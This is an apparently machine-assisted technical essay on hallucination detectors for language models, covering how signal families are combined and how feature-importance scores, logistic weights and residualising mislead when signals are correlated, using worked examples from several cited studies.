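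### Counting corrected errors

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the families' errors overlap. They set each single-family detector to flag as many answers as were wrong. Among the answers that the hidden-state detector misclassified, they then counted how many each of the other detectors classified correctly. The other families corrected a third to a half of these errors, and the researchers conclude that the families are complementary.

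An invented example shows the flaw in this count. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and each detector flags 500.

| | Weak detector right | Weak detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong detector right | 620 | 180 |
| Strong detector wrong | 80 | 120 |

The weak detector corrects 80 of the strong detector's 200 errors, or 40%, but it misclassifies 180 answers that the strong detector gets right. Following the weak detector at every disagreement would therefore add 100 errors. It helps only if its scores indicate which disagreements it is right about.

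A coin flip used in place of the weak detector would get half of all the answers right, including 100 of the strong detector's 200 errors. By this count, the coin flip corrects more errors than a detector that is right 70% of the time.

The same holds when hallucinations are more common than correct answers. If a detector flags exactly as many answers as are wrong, its missed hallucinations and false alarms are equal in number. Suppose 70% of answers are wrong and a second detector flags 70% of all answers at random. It will catch 70% of the first detector's misses and clear 30% of its false alarms. Since these are equally common, it corrects half the first detector's errors. A corrected share of a third to a half is therefore no better than chance and is poor evidence that the families are complementary.

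It suggests that the detectors' errors overlap. If a better-than-chance detector's errors were independent of the hidden-state detector's within each class, it would correct more than half of the hidden-state detector's errors. In the example, it would correct 70% of them, or 140 of the 200, rather than the actual 80.

Within-class correlation captures this overlap because it compares the detectors on all the answers, whereas the count uses only the bottom row of the table. If the table is the same for hallucinated and correct answers, the within-class correlation between the two detectors' errors is 0.33. The correlation is zero for the coin flip, even though the coin flip adds nothing. AUROC gains on new questions are therefore much better evidence than either measure.

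A second analysis by Liu and colleagues counts added errors as well as corrected ones. They replaced one family's inputs with their averages in a trained encoder and recorded which decisions changed. For answers given with passages, replacing the attention inputs changed 6.5% of decisions, and the original decision was right in 81% of those cases. Attention therefore raised the share of correct decisions by about 4 percentage points. For answers from memory, the replacement changed 3.4% of decisions, and the original was right in only 57% of them, so attention's net gain was about 0.5 points. These figures probably overstate what a developer would lose by leaving attention out, since a retrained encoder could make more use of the other families.

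The attention family's value also depends on the passages, because it mostly favours answers that appear word for word in them. On NQ, the passages lowered the model's accuracy from 42.7% to 32.5%, and the share of attention's changes that were right fell from 81% to 67%. When a wrong answer appeared in the passage, attention's changes were almost always wrong.

### Other tests of joining internal signals

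Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, trained separate classifiers on token probabilities, attention, feed-forward activations and attribution scores, which estimate how much each word of the question influenced the answer. They reported that a classifier with all four inputs did not improve on the separate ones, and it did worse than the best of them in at least 14 of 15 settings.

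Snyder and colleagues suggest that the joint classifier had too many inputs and an awkward mixture of network types. It received a probability for every token in the vocabulary, whereas BEATRICE reduces each distribution to five numbers. The attribution scores also performed close to chance on most datasets. The study shows that combining all the signals at once can fail, but it is weak evidence that they contained no complementary information.

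*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a much smaller set of signals. At each layer, it takes the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, and converts each into probabilities over the vocabulary using the model's final output layer. The detector uses only the entropy of each distribution, or three numbers per layer. The next table shows their AUROCs, averaged over three models and four datasets.

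| Numbers used at each layer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Residual-stream entropy | 0.868 |
| Residual-stream and feed-forward entropy | 0.893 |
| Residual-stream and attention entropy | 0.897 |
| All three entropies | 0.909 |
| All three, plus attention–feed-forward disagreement | 0.911 |

The three entropies together beat every smaller set in all 12 settings. Adding the disagreement between the attention and feed-forward distributions raised AUROC by 0.001 on average and by at most 0.006. Adding a measure of how each layer's distribution differs from the last layer's raised it by less than 0.001, although that measure alone had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89.

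As a control, Yang and colleagues also gave the detector three copies of the residual-stream entropy instead of three different entropies. With logistic regression, the copies changed AUROC by no more than 0.0001. With a neural network, they raised it by an average of 0.012, even though they contained no new information. With the same kind of network, the three different entropies raised AUROC by 0.052 over a single copy, so most of that gain must come from the signals themselves.

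BEATRICE's gains are small enough for such side effects to matter. It combines three neural networks, and averaging several networks often improves predictions even when they all read the same signals. On NQ from memory, a single encoder with all four families gained 0.018 over hidden states, so the extra signals probably explain that gain. On NQ with passages, only the set of three encoders improved on hidden states. Comparing BEATRICE with three hidden-state encoders trained from different random starting points would show how much of that improvement comes from using several networks.

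The largest reported gain comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks ("experts") and a router that picks a few for each token. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, combined six routing signals, such as the router's entropy, with hidden-state and attention scores. On one model, OLMoE, boosted trees reached an average AUROC of 0.882, which the researchers describe as a gain of 0.197 over the best routing signal.

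The combination should be compared with its best single input, which gives a much smaller gain. On OLMoE, its AUROC is 0.189 higher than that of the best routing signal (0.693), but only 0.065 higher than that of the hidden-state score (0.817), which is also one of its inputs. On Gemma-4-26B, the gain over the best single signal is 0.028. The choice of classifier also mattered. With the same inputs on OLMoE, a random forest reached 0.733 and a transformer network 0.610, both well below the hidden-state score alone.

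The OLMoE figures are also imprecise. In three of the five test sets, only 19 to 22 of the 400 answers were correct, so each correct answer accounts for about 5% of the pairs that determine the AUROC.

Some of the combination's accuracy may also come from detecting whether the prompt contained evidence, much as the caption detectors relied on word position. Fonseca and colleagues generated half of the training answers with supporting evidence in the prompt and half without it. OLMoE hallucinated in 99.7% of its answers without evidence and 66.2% of those with it. On these answers, a detector that used only the presence of evidence would have an AUROC of 0.80 for OLMoE and 0.86 for Gemma. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing answers with and without passages separately.

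## Thirty-one features and what their importance scores show

Liu and colleagues could train a detector on every subset of their four families of signals. With 31 features there are more than two billion subsets, so researchers usually give each feature an importance score instead. Bera and colleagues did this for BEACON, a detector with an average AUROC of 0.812. They report that semantic entropy ranks first, with 11.6% of the importance, although its AUROC on its own is only 0.595. They conclude that combining signals is essential, but their figures support a weaker conclusion, partly because the strongest single signal in their comparison has the wrong sign.

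BEACON calls a language model about 30 times per question. The calls produce one standard answer, 25 more generated with some randomness, one given after step-by-step reasoning, and one to a reworded question. Fifteen of the features use only these texts, and the others need token probabilities or other numbers from inside the model. LightGBM, a program that fits boosted trees, combines the features into a risk score. Bera and colleagues tested BEACON on answers from one model, Mistral-7B, to questions pooled from seven sets.

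### A signal that ranks answers backwards

Cluster entropy, also in the comparison, apparently measures how widely the replies spread over groups of similar answers. Its AUROC is 0.2806, so reversing the signal would give 0.7194, well above the 0.595 of the signal that Bera and colleagues treat as the best. BEACON's gain over the best single signal would then shrink from 0.217 to 0.093.

The 0.2806 is unlikely to be a typo, because cluster entropy's average precision (a way of calculating AUPRC) is also below chance, at 0.516 compared with about 0.61. This would be expected if cluster entropy ranks answers backwards. Bera and colleagues say they used raw scores without a classifier to keep the comparison honest, and they don't mention aligning the signs.

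The importance table also assigns the 11.6% to cluster entropy. Semantic entropy has an importance of 11.5% in a version that uses 20 replies and 7.1% in the version with the AUROC of 0.595. The top-ranked feature is therefore also the strongest one alone when its scores are reversed, so there is no paradox of a top-ranked feature that barely works by itself.

A developer has to choose a signal's direction using the training data, because choosing the better direction on the test answers guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5, even for a useless signal. If a useless signal's AUROC has a standard error of 0.05, its better direction will average 0.54. This matters little for cluster entropy, because BEACON has more than 5,000 training answers and the signal's AUROC is far from 0.5. But the right direction on one model can be wrong on another, as it was for the contradiction score on Gemma.

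A fairer baseline would fit a small classifier to each feature separately, using the same labels as BEACON, because BEACON learns the direction of every feature from those labels and the raw scores are not fitted to them.

The remaining gain of 0.093 is also uncertain because BEACON's 0.812 is an average over five splits of the data, while each baseline's score comes from a single split. If that single split was the one on which BEACON scored 0.794, the gain would be 0.075.

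### Telling the datasets apart

Pooling the seven datasets makes detection look easier than it is. Mistral-7B hallucinated on 27% of BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, but on 85% of the multi-fact questions in MuSiQue. Suppose a detector ignored the answer and simply gave each question the hallucination rate of its dataset. With the counts and rates that Bera and colleagues list for each dataset, its AUROC would be 0.777, only 0.035 below BEACON's. (Those counts add up to 6,017 answers, although the stated total is 7,617.)

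When Bera and colleagues trained and tested detectors separately within each dataset, AUROC averaged 0.634, ranging from 0.541 on BoolQ to 0.751 on TruthfulQA. Each detector had at most about 800 training answers, so part of the drop from 0.812 probably comes from having less data. Much of the rest may occur because these detectors can't use differences between datasets.

BEACON has no feature that names the dataset, but it may still be able to infer which dataset a reply came from. Bera and colleagues normalise each feature within each dataset, which equalises the averages but leaves other differences. For example, if all the replies to a question agree, their entropy is exactly 0. Normalising turns that 0 into −0.8 in a dataset where entropy has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but into −1.5 where the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.6. Boosted trees can isolate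 such values and learn the hallucination rate that goes with each.

The mix of datasets could also explain why higher cluster entropy is associated with correct answers instead of hallucinations. If replies vary more on the datasets where the model is usually right, the pooled data will show this association regardless of how entropy relates to correctness within each dataset. Computing the AUROC of cluster entropy separately for each dataset would settle this.

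### How boosted trees assign importance

Bera and colleagues calculated importance with XGBoost, another program for boosted trees. Each split in a tree divides answers into two groups by comparing one feature with a threshold, and the split's gain is how much it lowers the training loss. For example, if half of 100 answers are hallucinated, giving each a risk of 50% produces a logarithmic loss of 100 × ln 2 = 69.3. If a split creates two groups of 50 with hallucination rates of 80% and 20%, the loss falls to 50.0, so the gain is about 19.3.

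XGBoost's documentation defines a feature's importance as its share of the total gain over all splits. ELI5, a Python library for explaining models, uses "gain" for the average over a feature's splits. A feature used in many splits with small gains could rank high by the total and low by the average, and Bera and colleagues don't say which they used.

When two features are correlated, splitting on one can reduce the gain from splitting on the other. Suppose the second feature is an exact copy of the first. Before the tree splits on either, both have a gain of 19.3. After it splits on the first, splitting on the copy at the same threshold separates nothing more, so the gain is zero. One feature's importance score can therefore include gain from information that both contain.

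How importance is divided among identical features depends on the software and its settings. In an online discussion, *Why does sklearn tree model "split" feature importance within identical features?*, a user reports that XGBoost assigns all the importance to one copy, while scikit-learn's trees divide it. XGBoost can divide it too if each tree may use only a random subset of the features, because the subset sometimes includes only one of the copies.

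Two of BEACON's features contain exactly the same information. One is the average similarity between replies, and the other is the average disagreement, defined as 1 minus that similarity. Their importances are 3.7% and 4.1%, which rank sixth and fifth. If BEACON had included only one of them, that feature might have received the full 7.8% and ranked third, ahead of the standard version of semantic entropy.

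Gain also has no sign, so the ranking doesn't show that cluster entropy is related to hallucination in the opposite direction from the one expected. Because XGBoost measures gain on the training answers, a split that fits a chance pattern counts toward a feature's importance just as a useful split does.

A better test is to remove features and retrain. BEACON had an AUROC of 0.780 with four features and 0.789 with all 31 in the same test. The other 27 features hold about 70% of the total importance but add only 0.009 to the AUROC. They may still be informative, since many of them probably repeat what the four already contain. But the small gain contradicts the claim by Bera and colleagues that the features beyond semantic entropy are "essential, not redundant", at least for most of them.

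They also note that the first feature to need token probabilities ranks only 12th, and infer that a text-only version would lose very little. Importance scores cannot show this either, because the 16 features that need more than text could each score low by sharing credit with one another and still be useful as a group.

### Why logistic weights mislead

The weights in a logistic combination depend on the units of the signals, even though having one signed weight per signal seems easier to interpret. According to the manual for XGBoost's R version, published by the R Project, the importance of a feature in a linear model is its absolute weight, and the ranking is meaningful only if all the features are on the same scale. In BEACON, a measure of how the replies spread out in vector space reached 5 × 10¹¹ in some datasets, so it would have a tiny weight even if it were influential.

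Putting the signals on one scale does not remove the uncertainty in the weights. For linear regression, Sharma and colleagues derive the variance of a fitted weight, given the observed features, as

variance of weight = (V/N) × 1/(1 − R²),

where V is the variance in the outcome that the features leave unexplained and N is the number of examples. The last factor is the variance inflation factor from the constructed example. For two signals with a correlation of 0.97, it is 1/(1 − 0.97²), or about 17. The standard error of each weight is then √17, or 4.1, times what it would be with uncorrelated signals. A developer would need about 17 times as many labels to estimate the weight equally well. Logistic regression has a more complicated formula, but correlation affects it similarly.

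In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of atomic radius has a factor of around 10,000, yet this feature has one of the largest weights. When Sharma and colleagues refitted the model on 500 random samples of 810 materials, many weights varied by at least their average size.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, published unusually full diagnostics for a small logistic combination. Its task is to predict, before a developer fine-tunes a language model on a dataset, whether the training will make a particular failure more common. The failures include hallucination, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The combination uses four features:

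- the failure's base rate in earlier training runs
- a rating of how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure
- the highest such rating the dataset gets for any failure
- how often the model shows the failure before training.

The researchers fitted the weights to 2,336 combinations of model, dataset and failure and tested them on 426 others. With all four features, the test AUROC was 0.797.

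| Feature | Weight | Variance inflation factor | AUROC alone | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the failure | 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.713 | 0.655 |
| Push towards this failure | −0.79 | 16.0 | 0.717 | 0.802 |
| Strongest push towards any failure | 2.81 | 16.0 | 0.688 | 0.809 |
| Model's rate before training | −0.19 | 1.2 | 0.410 | 0.782 |

The two ratings correlate at 0.97 because one is the maximum of a set that includes the other. The push towards this failure is the best single feature, but its weight is negative. Chen, Lee and colleagues call the feature a suppressor and reject the literal reading, that training data which coherently teaches deception makes deception less likely. When they forbade negative weights, this feature's weight became zero and the AUROC rose slightly to 0.802.

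A significance test would not have exposed the problem. The negative weight has a p-value of 0.006, or 0.031 after adjusting for the many examples that share a dataset. The test checks whether the weight differs from zero when the other features stay fixed. But the two ratings nearly always move together, so the result is a poor guide to what each one contributes.

The size of a weight is also an unreliable measure of a feature's importance here. The "strongest push" feature has by far the largest weight, but refitting without it raises the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.809.

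For a given failure type, the base rate is the same number for every dataset, so it cannot predict which datasets will cause that failure, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. It still looks indispensable in the table. As in BEACON's pooled data, much of the apparent accuracy comes from differences between groups of examples.

### Accurate predictions from arbitrary weights

A detector can rank answers well even when its weights are a poor guide to each signal's importance. Suppose two signals each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.97. One detector weights them 1 and 1, and another weights them 3 and −1. Although the second signal's weight is positive in one detector and negative in the other, the detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.97 and rank most answers in nearly the same order.

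This is because the second detector's score equals the first's plus twice the difference between the signals. That difference has a standard deviation of only 0.24, so adding twice its value changes the score very little. Many pairs of weights therefore fit the labels almost equally well, and the pair that training produces can depend on small chance variations in the data. The predictions stay accurate as long as the signals remain closely correlated, which they may not on new kinds of answers.

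Overfitting does not explain the opposite signs that Sharma and colleagues found in the superconductor data. The regression explained 73.8% of the variance in its training data and 73.5% in new data, and its weights were fairly stable from sample to sample.

A ridge penalty makes the weights steadier and usually gives each one the same sign as its feature's own correlation with the outcome. But Sharma and colleagues warn against treating even these weights as importance scores. The pattern of weights can change drastically with the strength of the penalty, even when accuracy hardly changes, so the ranking partly reflects the penalty the developer chose.

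### What each importance measure answers

Different importance measures capture different things, and they can disagree completely when signals are correlated. Suppose a detector combines three signals with normally distributed scores, as in the constructed example. A and B are strong and nearly identical, each with a separation of 1.2, and their within-class correlation is 0.97. C is weaker, with a separation of 0.6, but is independent of both. Half the answers are hallucinated. With the best weights, the detector has an AUROC of 0.830.

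| Measure | Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC alone | How well does the signal rank answers by itself? | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.664 |
| Loss when dropped | How much worse is a detector refitted without it? | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| Loss when shuffled | How much does this particular detector rely on it? | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Shapley value | How much does it add, averaged over every order of adding the signals? | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.072 |

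The loss when dropped makes the two strongest signals look useless and the weakest look by far the most important. Each strong signal is unnecessary only because the other remains. A developer who removed both because of these scores would lower the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.664. Similarly, Chen, Lee and colleagues found that removing either of their correlated ratings slightly raised the AUROC, but removing both lowered it from 0.797 to 0.736. The measure is still the right one for deciding whether to stop collecting a single signal, provided the developer recalculates it after each removal.

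Shuffling, also called permutation importance, randomly reassigns one signal's values among the test answers and measures the drop in AUROC, without changing the detector. The drop depends on how the fit happened to divide the weight between A and B. If the detector had put all of that weight on A, its AUROC would be almost the same, 0.829, but shuffling A would lower it by 0.262 and shuffling B would not change it.

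Shuffling also creates combinations of values that never occur. SLDS LMU's *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a chapter on importance measures, illustrates this with bicycle rental data, where shuffling the day of the week produces a row that describes an ordinary Wednesday as a non-working day. In the example here, shuffling raises the standard deviation of the difference between A and B from 0.24 to 1.65. The measured loss then depends on how the detector handles pairs of scores that will never occur in use.

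Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Three signals can be added to a detector in six orders. Signal A raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.802 when it is added first, but by at most 0.002 when it is added after B. A's Shapley value is its average gain over the six orders, 0.129. The three signals' values add up to 0.330, the whole gain over chance. Shapley values avoid the zeros that dropping signals produces, but A's value still depends on which other signals are present. Deleting B would raise it to 0.233.

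Software often calculates Shapley values for individual predictions. CatBoost, another boosted-tree library, takes the difference between an answer's score and the average prediction and divides it among the features. This can show why a detector gave an answer a high score but not whether the score was justified, because the calculation does not use the answer's label.

### Shuffling whole groups of features

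One way to handle near-copies is to shuffle them together. When A and B are shuffled as a pair, the detector's AUROC falls by 0.264, from 0.830 to 0.566. This drop shows that the detector relies heavily on the pair, but it overstates how much performance a developer would lose by removing both features, since a detector refitted without them would still reach 0.664 using C.

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used grouped shuffling to study detectors in English and Arabic. Their features fall into three groups, taken from hidden states, attention and token probabilities. The first two groups measure how much the hidden states or attention patterns change from one sampled layer to the next. A model with 32 layers gives 30 attention features, and neighbouring ones may well carry much of the same information, so shuffling them one at a time could make each look unimportant.

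The researchers repeated each shuffle 20 times without refitting the detector, a small neural network. When the detectors worked in the language they were trained on, they relied overwhelmingly on hidden states. The researchers also retrained the network on each group alone and on every pair of groups, and they say the two analyses agree. But for English questions, the retraining results look rather different from the shuffling results. This table shows the retrained detectors' AUROCs, averaged over six language models. The average with all three groups is 0.719.

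| Group | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other two groups | Loss when dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.690 | 0.716 | 0.003 |
| Attention | 0.691 | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Token probabilities | 0.645 | 0.701 | 0.018 |

Hidden states and attention do equally well alone, and each can largely replace the other. Dropping hidden states hardly hurts performance, and it raised the AUROC for three of the six models. Token probabilities are the weakest group alone, but dropping them hurts performance the most, as with signal C. With only 193 test questions, differences this small could be due to chance, so the table is weak evidence that token probabilities matter most. It does show that a detector can rely heavily on hidden states and still do about as well without them.

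The shuffling results also include all the same-language tests, two of them in Arabic, which could account for part of the disagreement. The main reason is probably that shuffling measures how much the trained network uses each feature, while retraining measures how well it could do without them.

When Alansari and colleagues trained a detector in one language and tested it in the other, all three feature groups had similarly small importance scores. Some scores were negative, meaning that shuffling the group improved the AUROC. The researchers interpret negative scores as a sign that the features are uninformative or harmful. A group with no information should score close to zero or slightly below it, because its real values are no better than shuffled ones. A clearly negative score suggests that the group is informative but that the relationship the detector learned is reversed in the new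 language. Refitting the detector on a few labelled answers in that language might then help more than deleting the group.

### Changing the input or the model

All these measures analyze signals that have already been recorded, so they can show that a detector relies on a signal, but not what makes that signal rise on hallucinated answers. In the caption experiments, any of them could have ranked PAS highly, and only changing the preceding text revealed that PAS mostly tracked word position. Shuffling changes the detector's inputs, but not the language model or its answers.

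A similar experiment could test whether BEACON responds to the type of question. A researcher could rewrite BoolQ's yes-or-no questions as open questions about the same facts, have the model answer both versions, and keep the pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, so that only the form of the question differs. If BEACON's risk scores rose sharply for the open versions, much of its pooled AUROC would come from recognising the kind of question. If they barely moved, the form of the question could not explain why the detector works.

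With an open model, researchers can also intervene inside the network. They could keep an answer's text fixed, replace one attention head's output with its average, and recalculate the signals. If a signal then stopped separating hallucinated answers from correct ones, its success would depend on that head. Testing two correlated signals this way would show whether they fail together because they rely on the same part of the model, which correlations and importance scores cannot establish.

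## Removing shared variance before signals are combined

Some developers try to avoid the problems of overlapping signals by removing the overlap before combining the signals. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, did this for six of their 18 signals but don't report testing whether it helped. Removing the overlap cannot make any difference for some kinds of detector.

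### A second model as the reader

Their detector estimates whether a source document supports an answer. A small open model (the proxy analyser) reads the source, the question and the answer, and the detector computes signals from that model's internal states. Because the detector doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, it also works for answers from closed models such as GPT-4. The researchers tried seven analysers, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

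The signals include attention to the source, word overlap between the answer and the source, and the score of a separate hallucination detector. Some have a value for every layer or attention head, so each answer yields between 491 and 2,135 numbers. Logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees each make a prediction from these numbers, and a second logistic regression combines the predictions.

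Signal 6 is conditional perplexity, which is high when the analyser assigns low probability to the answer's words given the text before them. Signal 13 is the slope of the logits over the last eight layers. A logit is a token's raw score before conversion to a probability, so the slope measures how fast that score changes across those layers. Both signals depend on the analyser's token predictions and probably overlap. Singh and colleagues try to make them uncorrelated by orthogonalising each against the other. They also orthogonalise four attention signals against the average attention to the source.

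On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported passages, the best version for each analyser had an AUROC between 0.814 and 0.837. Singh and colleagues compare this with ReDeEP, a detector that combines two scores from inside the generating model and has an AUROC of 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. The two methods were probably tested on different answers, since ReDeEP needs the generator's internal states and RAGTruth includes answers from GPT-4, whose internal states aren't available.

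ReDeEP may also be a weak baseline. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) presents ReDeEP as the state of the art and attributes most of the state-of-the-art performance to spurious correlations. Answer length could be one source of these correlations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) found that token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75 on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-13B.

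The proxy detector did worse on LLM-AggreFact, a dataset it had not seen in training, where its AUROC was 0.733 to 0.768. Between six and nine signals reversed direction there, depending on the analyser. Three of the six orthogonalised signals were stable across all seven analysers, compared with three of the other 13. The difference is mildly encouraging, but the original versions of the orthogonalised signals might have been just as stable.

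### Residualising one signal on another

Developers usually orthogonalise signals by residualising them. To residualise signal 2 (s₂) on signal 1 (s₁), a developer fits a line that predicts s₂ from s₁ and keeps the prediction errors, or residuals. If both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is r, the line has slope r and the residual is s₂ − r·s₁. Its covariance with s₁ is r − r = 0.

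Singh and colleagues describe perplexity and logit slope as each orthogonalised against the other, but they give no formula or order. Suppose they computed both residuals from the original signals:

e₁ = s₁ − r·s₂ and e₂ = s₂ − r·s₁.

Each residual has a variance of 1 − r², and their covariance is r − 2r + r³ = −r(1 − r²). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −r, so the residuals are as strongly correlated as the original signals, but negatively. With r = 0.8, the variance is 0.36, the covariance is −0.288 and the correlation is −0.8.

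If they instead worked in sequence, residualising perplexity on the slope and then the slope on the new perplexity, the first regression would already make the correlation zero. The second would then fit a flat line and leave the slope signal unchanged. Their description therefore fits either a procedure that gives two signals with a correlation of −r or one that changes only perplexity. Reporting the correlation after this step would show which procedure they used.

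The residuals of the four attention signals are uncorrelated with average attention, but they can still correlate with each other. If two of these signals each have a correlation of 0.6 with average attention and 0.8 with each other, their residuals have a correlation of 0.69.

The order of a sequence matters when the weights are fixed. The two signals in the constructed example have separations of 1.2 and 0.6 and a within-class correlation of 0.8, and here each residual is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

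| Signals added with equal weights | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Both original signals | 0.749 |
| Both residuals, each computed from the original signals | 0.749 |
| Signal 1 and the residual of signal 2 | 0.618 |
| Signal 2 and the residual of signal 1 | 0.816 |

The second row equals the first because the two residuals add up to (1 − r)(s₁ + s₂), which ranks the answers in the same order. The third row is the worst because the residual of signal 2 is lower for hallucinated answers. Subtracting that residual instead of adding it would raise the AUROC to 0.816. A developer who keeps the stronger signal intact therefore has to check whether the other signal's residual is higher or lower for hallucinated answers.

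Other methods that treat both signals alike also leave their plain sum unchanged, apart from a constant factor. For example, ZCA-cor whitening removes the correlation while keeping each new signal as close as possible to its original. *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening* (2026) applies it to pairs of brain measurements, with a setting for how much of the correlation to remove. If the two signals are on the same scale, the whitened signals add up to a multiple of the original sum at every setting.

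The slope should also come from the correlation within each class. Suppose two signals are independent within each class, both have a separation of 1.2, and half the answers are hallucinated. Across all answers, the shared label alone produces a slope of 0.26. Residualising the second signal with that slope lowers its AUROC from 0.802 to 0.727, even though the signals had no shared error to remove. Subtracting each signal's class mean from its scores on the labelled training answers before fitting the line avoids this loss.

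### When residualising can change the result

Residualising has no effect on the predictions of an unpenalised logistic regression. The regression finds the best weighted sum of its inputs, and any weighted sum of the original signals is also a weighted sum of the residualised ones. The best combination in the constructed example is 2s₁ − s₂. If e₂ = s₂ − 0.8s₁ replaces signal 2, the weights become 1.2 and −1, because 1.2s₁ − e₂ is the same score. With both residuals, the weights become 3.33 and 1.67. The same holds for any invertible linear transformation (one that a second linear transformation can undo). Residualising is invertible as long as the detector also keeps signal 1 and the correlation is not 1 or −1.

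Residualising can change the predictions of a model fitted with a penalty on large weights, because the penalty depends on the scale and direction of the inputs. For this reason, Chen and colleagues normalised their caption signals before fitting. In the constructed example, the ridge penalty reduced the weight on the difference between the two signals. If a developer first replaces signal 2 with its rescaled residual, the same penalty shrinks both weights equally, and the detector again scores answers by 2s₁ − s₂. This raises AUROC from 0.825 to 0.829 while the correlation stays at 0.8. If the correlation drops to 0, however, AUROC falls to 0.715 with residualising, compared with 0.744 without it. Residualising can therefore remove some of the protection that a penalty provides if the correlation changes.

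Trees are affected because each split uses only one input. To separate answers by 2s₁ − s₂, a tree on the original signals needs many splits to approximate a diagonal line in small steps. It may need far fewer if the inputs include a residual or a difference. Singh and colleagues also give their detector a difference, the strength of the feed-forward outputs minus attention to the source. This might help a tree, but it adds nothing to a linear model that already has both parts.

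How well a fixed formula works can also depend on the transformation. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) uses measures based on the angles between hidden states to tell types of hallucination apart. The measures were nearly useless on the raw hidden states, but after whitening, one of them separated two of the types.

In the proxy detector, residualising could therefore have affected the three tree-based models and the first-stage logistic regression, if that regression was penalised. The effect was probably small, because the detector residualised only six of its inputs, which number several hundred or more. Attention to the source and the entropy of attention, measured separately for each head, make up 85% to 96% of the inputs, and these values are still correlated with one another. Retraining the same models on the original signals,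 with the same data splits, would measure the effect directly.

### Removing the effect of answer length

Residualising is more clearly useful when a signal contains a known source of noise. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) regressed uncertainty scores on output length and kept the residuals. Whole-answer surprisal rises with length. Perplexity and average entropy, which divide by length, fell as outputs got longer in the paper's data, so dividing by length seems to overcorrect.

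They tested the method on translation, where quality hardly depended on length. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best score's prediction rejection ratio, averaged over eight sets of translations, rose from 0.47 to 0.55 with quality measured by COMET. Scores that depended strongly on length improved the most. A measure of agreement between repeated outputs depended least on length and barely changed.

Here length acts as a suppressor. But on school mathematics longer answers were more often wrong, so removing the whole length trend would also remove evidence of error. For this task, Vashurin and colleagues used labelled answers to fit a second line predicting quality from length, then added that trend back. Perplexity improved by 0.09 on average, but whole-answer probability did not, perhaps because it already reflected the higher risk of long answers.

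Agnimo and colleagues divided Llama-2-13B's RAGTruth answers into five groups by length and found that the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. Length predicted hallucination in these answers better than any of the 46 uncertainty scores they tested. A developer who removed the effect of length from every signal without adding length back as a separate input would lose the best predictor in that comparison.

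### Dropping, averaging and compressing correlated signals

Some developers delete correlated signals instead of transforming them. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with 476 features from Qwen3-0.6b, a small open model. Of these, 448 measure how closely each sentence of an answer matches the part of the source that an attention head attends to most. The other 28 measure how much each layer's feed-forward component changes the model's token predictions, which the researchers interpret as the influence of memorised knowledge.

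Tan and colleagues reduced the 476 features to 341, mainly by filtering pairs with a correlation above 0.9. The best of four classifiers then reached an F1 score (which combines the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated sentences that are flagged) of 76.6% on held-out sentences from answers about company finances. They report no result without the filter, so its effect is unknown.

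Deleting one of two nearly identical signals usually does little harm, but sometimes the useful information is in the small difference between them. For example, each of the 28 feed-forward features compares the model's token predictions just before and just after one component, and those two sets of predictions may be very similar. If a developer had applied a correlation filter to the predictions themselves and deleted one set, nobody could have computed the feature.

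The next table compares several treatments of two signals with a within-class correlation of 0.95. In the middle column, the separations are 1.2 and 0.6, so the difference between the signals is informative. In the right-hand column, both separations are 1.2, so the difference contains only noise.

| Treatment | AUROC, separations 1.2 and 0.6 | AUROC, separations 1.2 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop signal 2 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
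| Average the two | 0.740 | 0.805 |
| Keep only the first principal component | 0.740 | 0.805 |
| Signal 1 and the residual of signal 2, equal weights | 0.929 | 0.757 |
| Best weights on both | 0.932 | 0.805 |

The fourth row assumes that the developer has set the residual's direction correctly. If half the answers are hallucinated, a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would drop a signal in both cases, which loses 0.130 in the middle column but only 0.003 in the right-hand one. Residualising with equal weights preserves the difference when it is useful, but when the difference is only noise, it gives that noise as much weight as the signal. A developer therefore can't choose between the treatments from the correlation alone, and needs labelled answers to check whether the difference predicts hallucination.

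*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) uses a similar threshold for two sets of features. It removes only the directions in which the two sets' correlation exceeds the threshold, because ordinary projection would remove every overlap, including complementary evidence. The method keeps weakly correlated directions, but it treats strongly correlated ones as redundant and so could discard a small, useful difference.

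Averaging signals within each family before combining families keeps near-copies of a weak signal from outweighing a stronger one. In the constructed example, averaging a strong signal with five near-copies of a weak one gives an AUROC of 0.724. Averaging the five copies first, then averaging the result with the strong signal, gives 0.818. This method discards all differences within a family, so it works best when the family's signals are similarly accurate.

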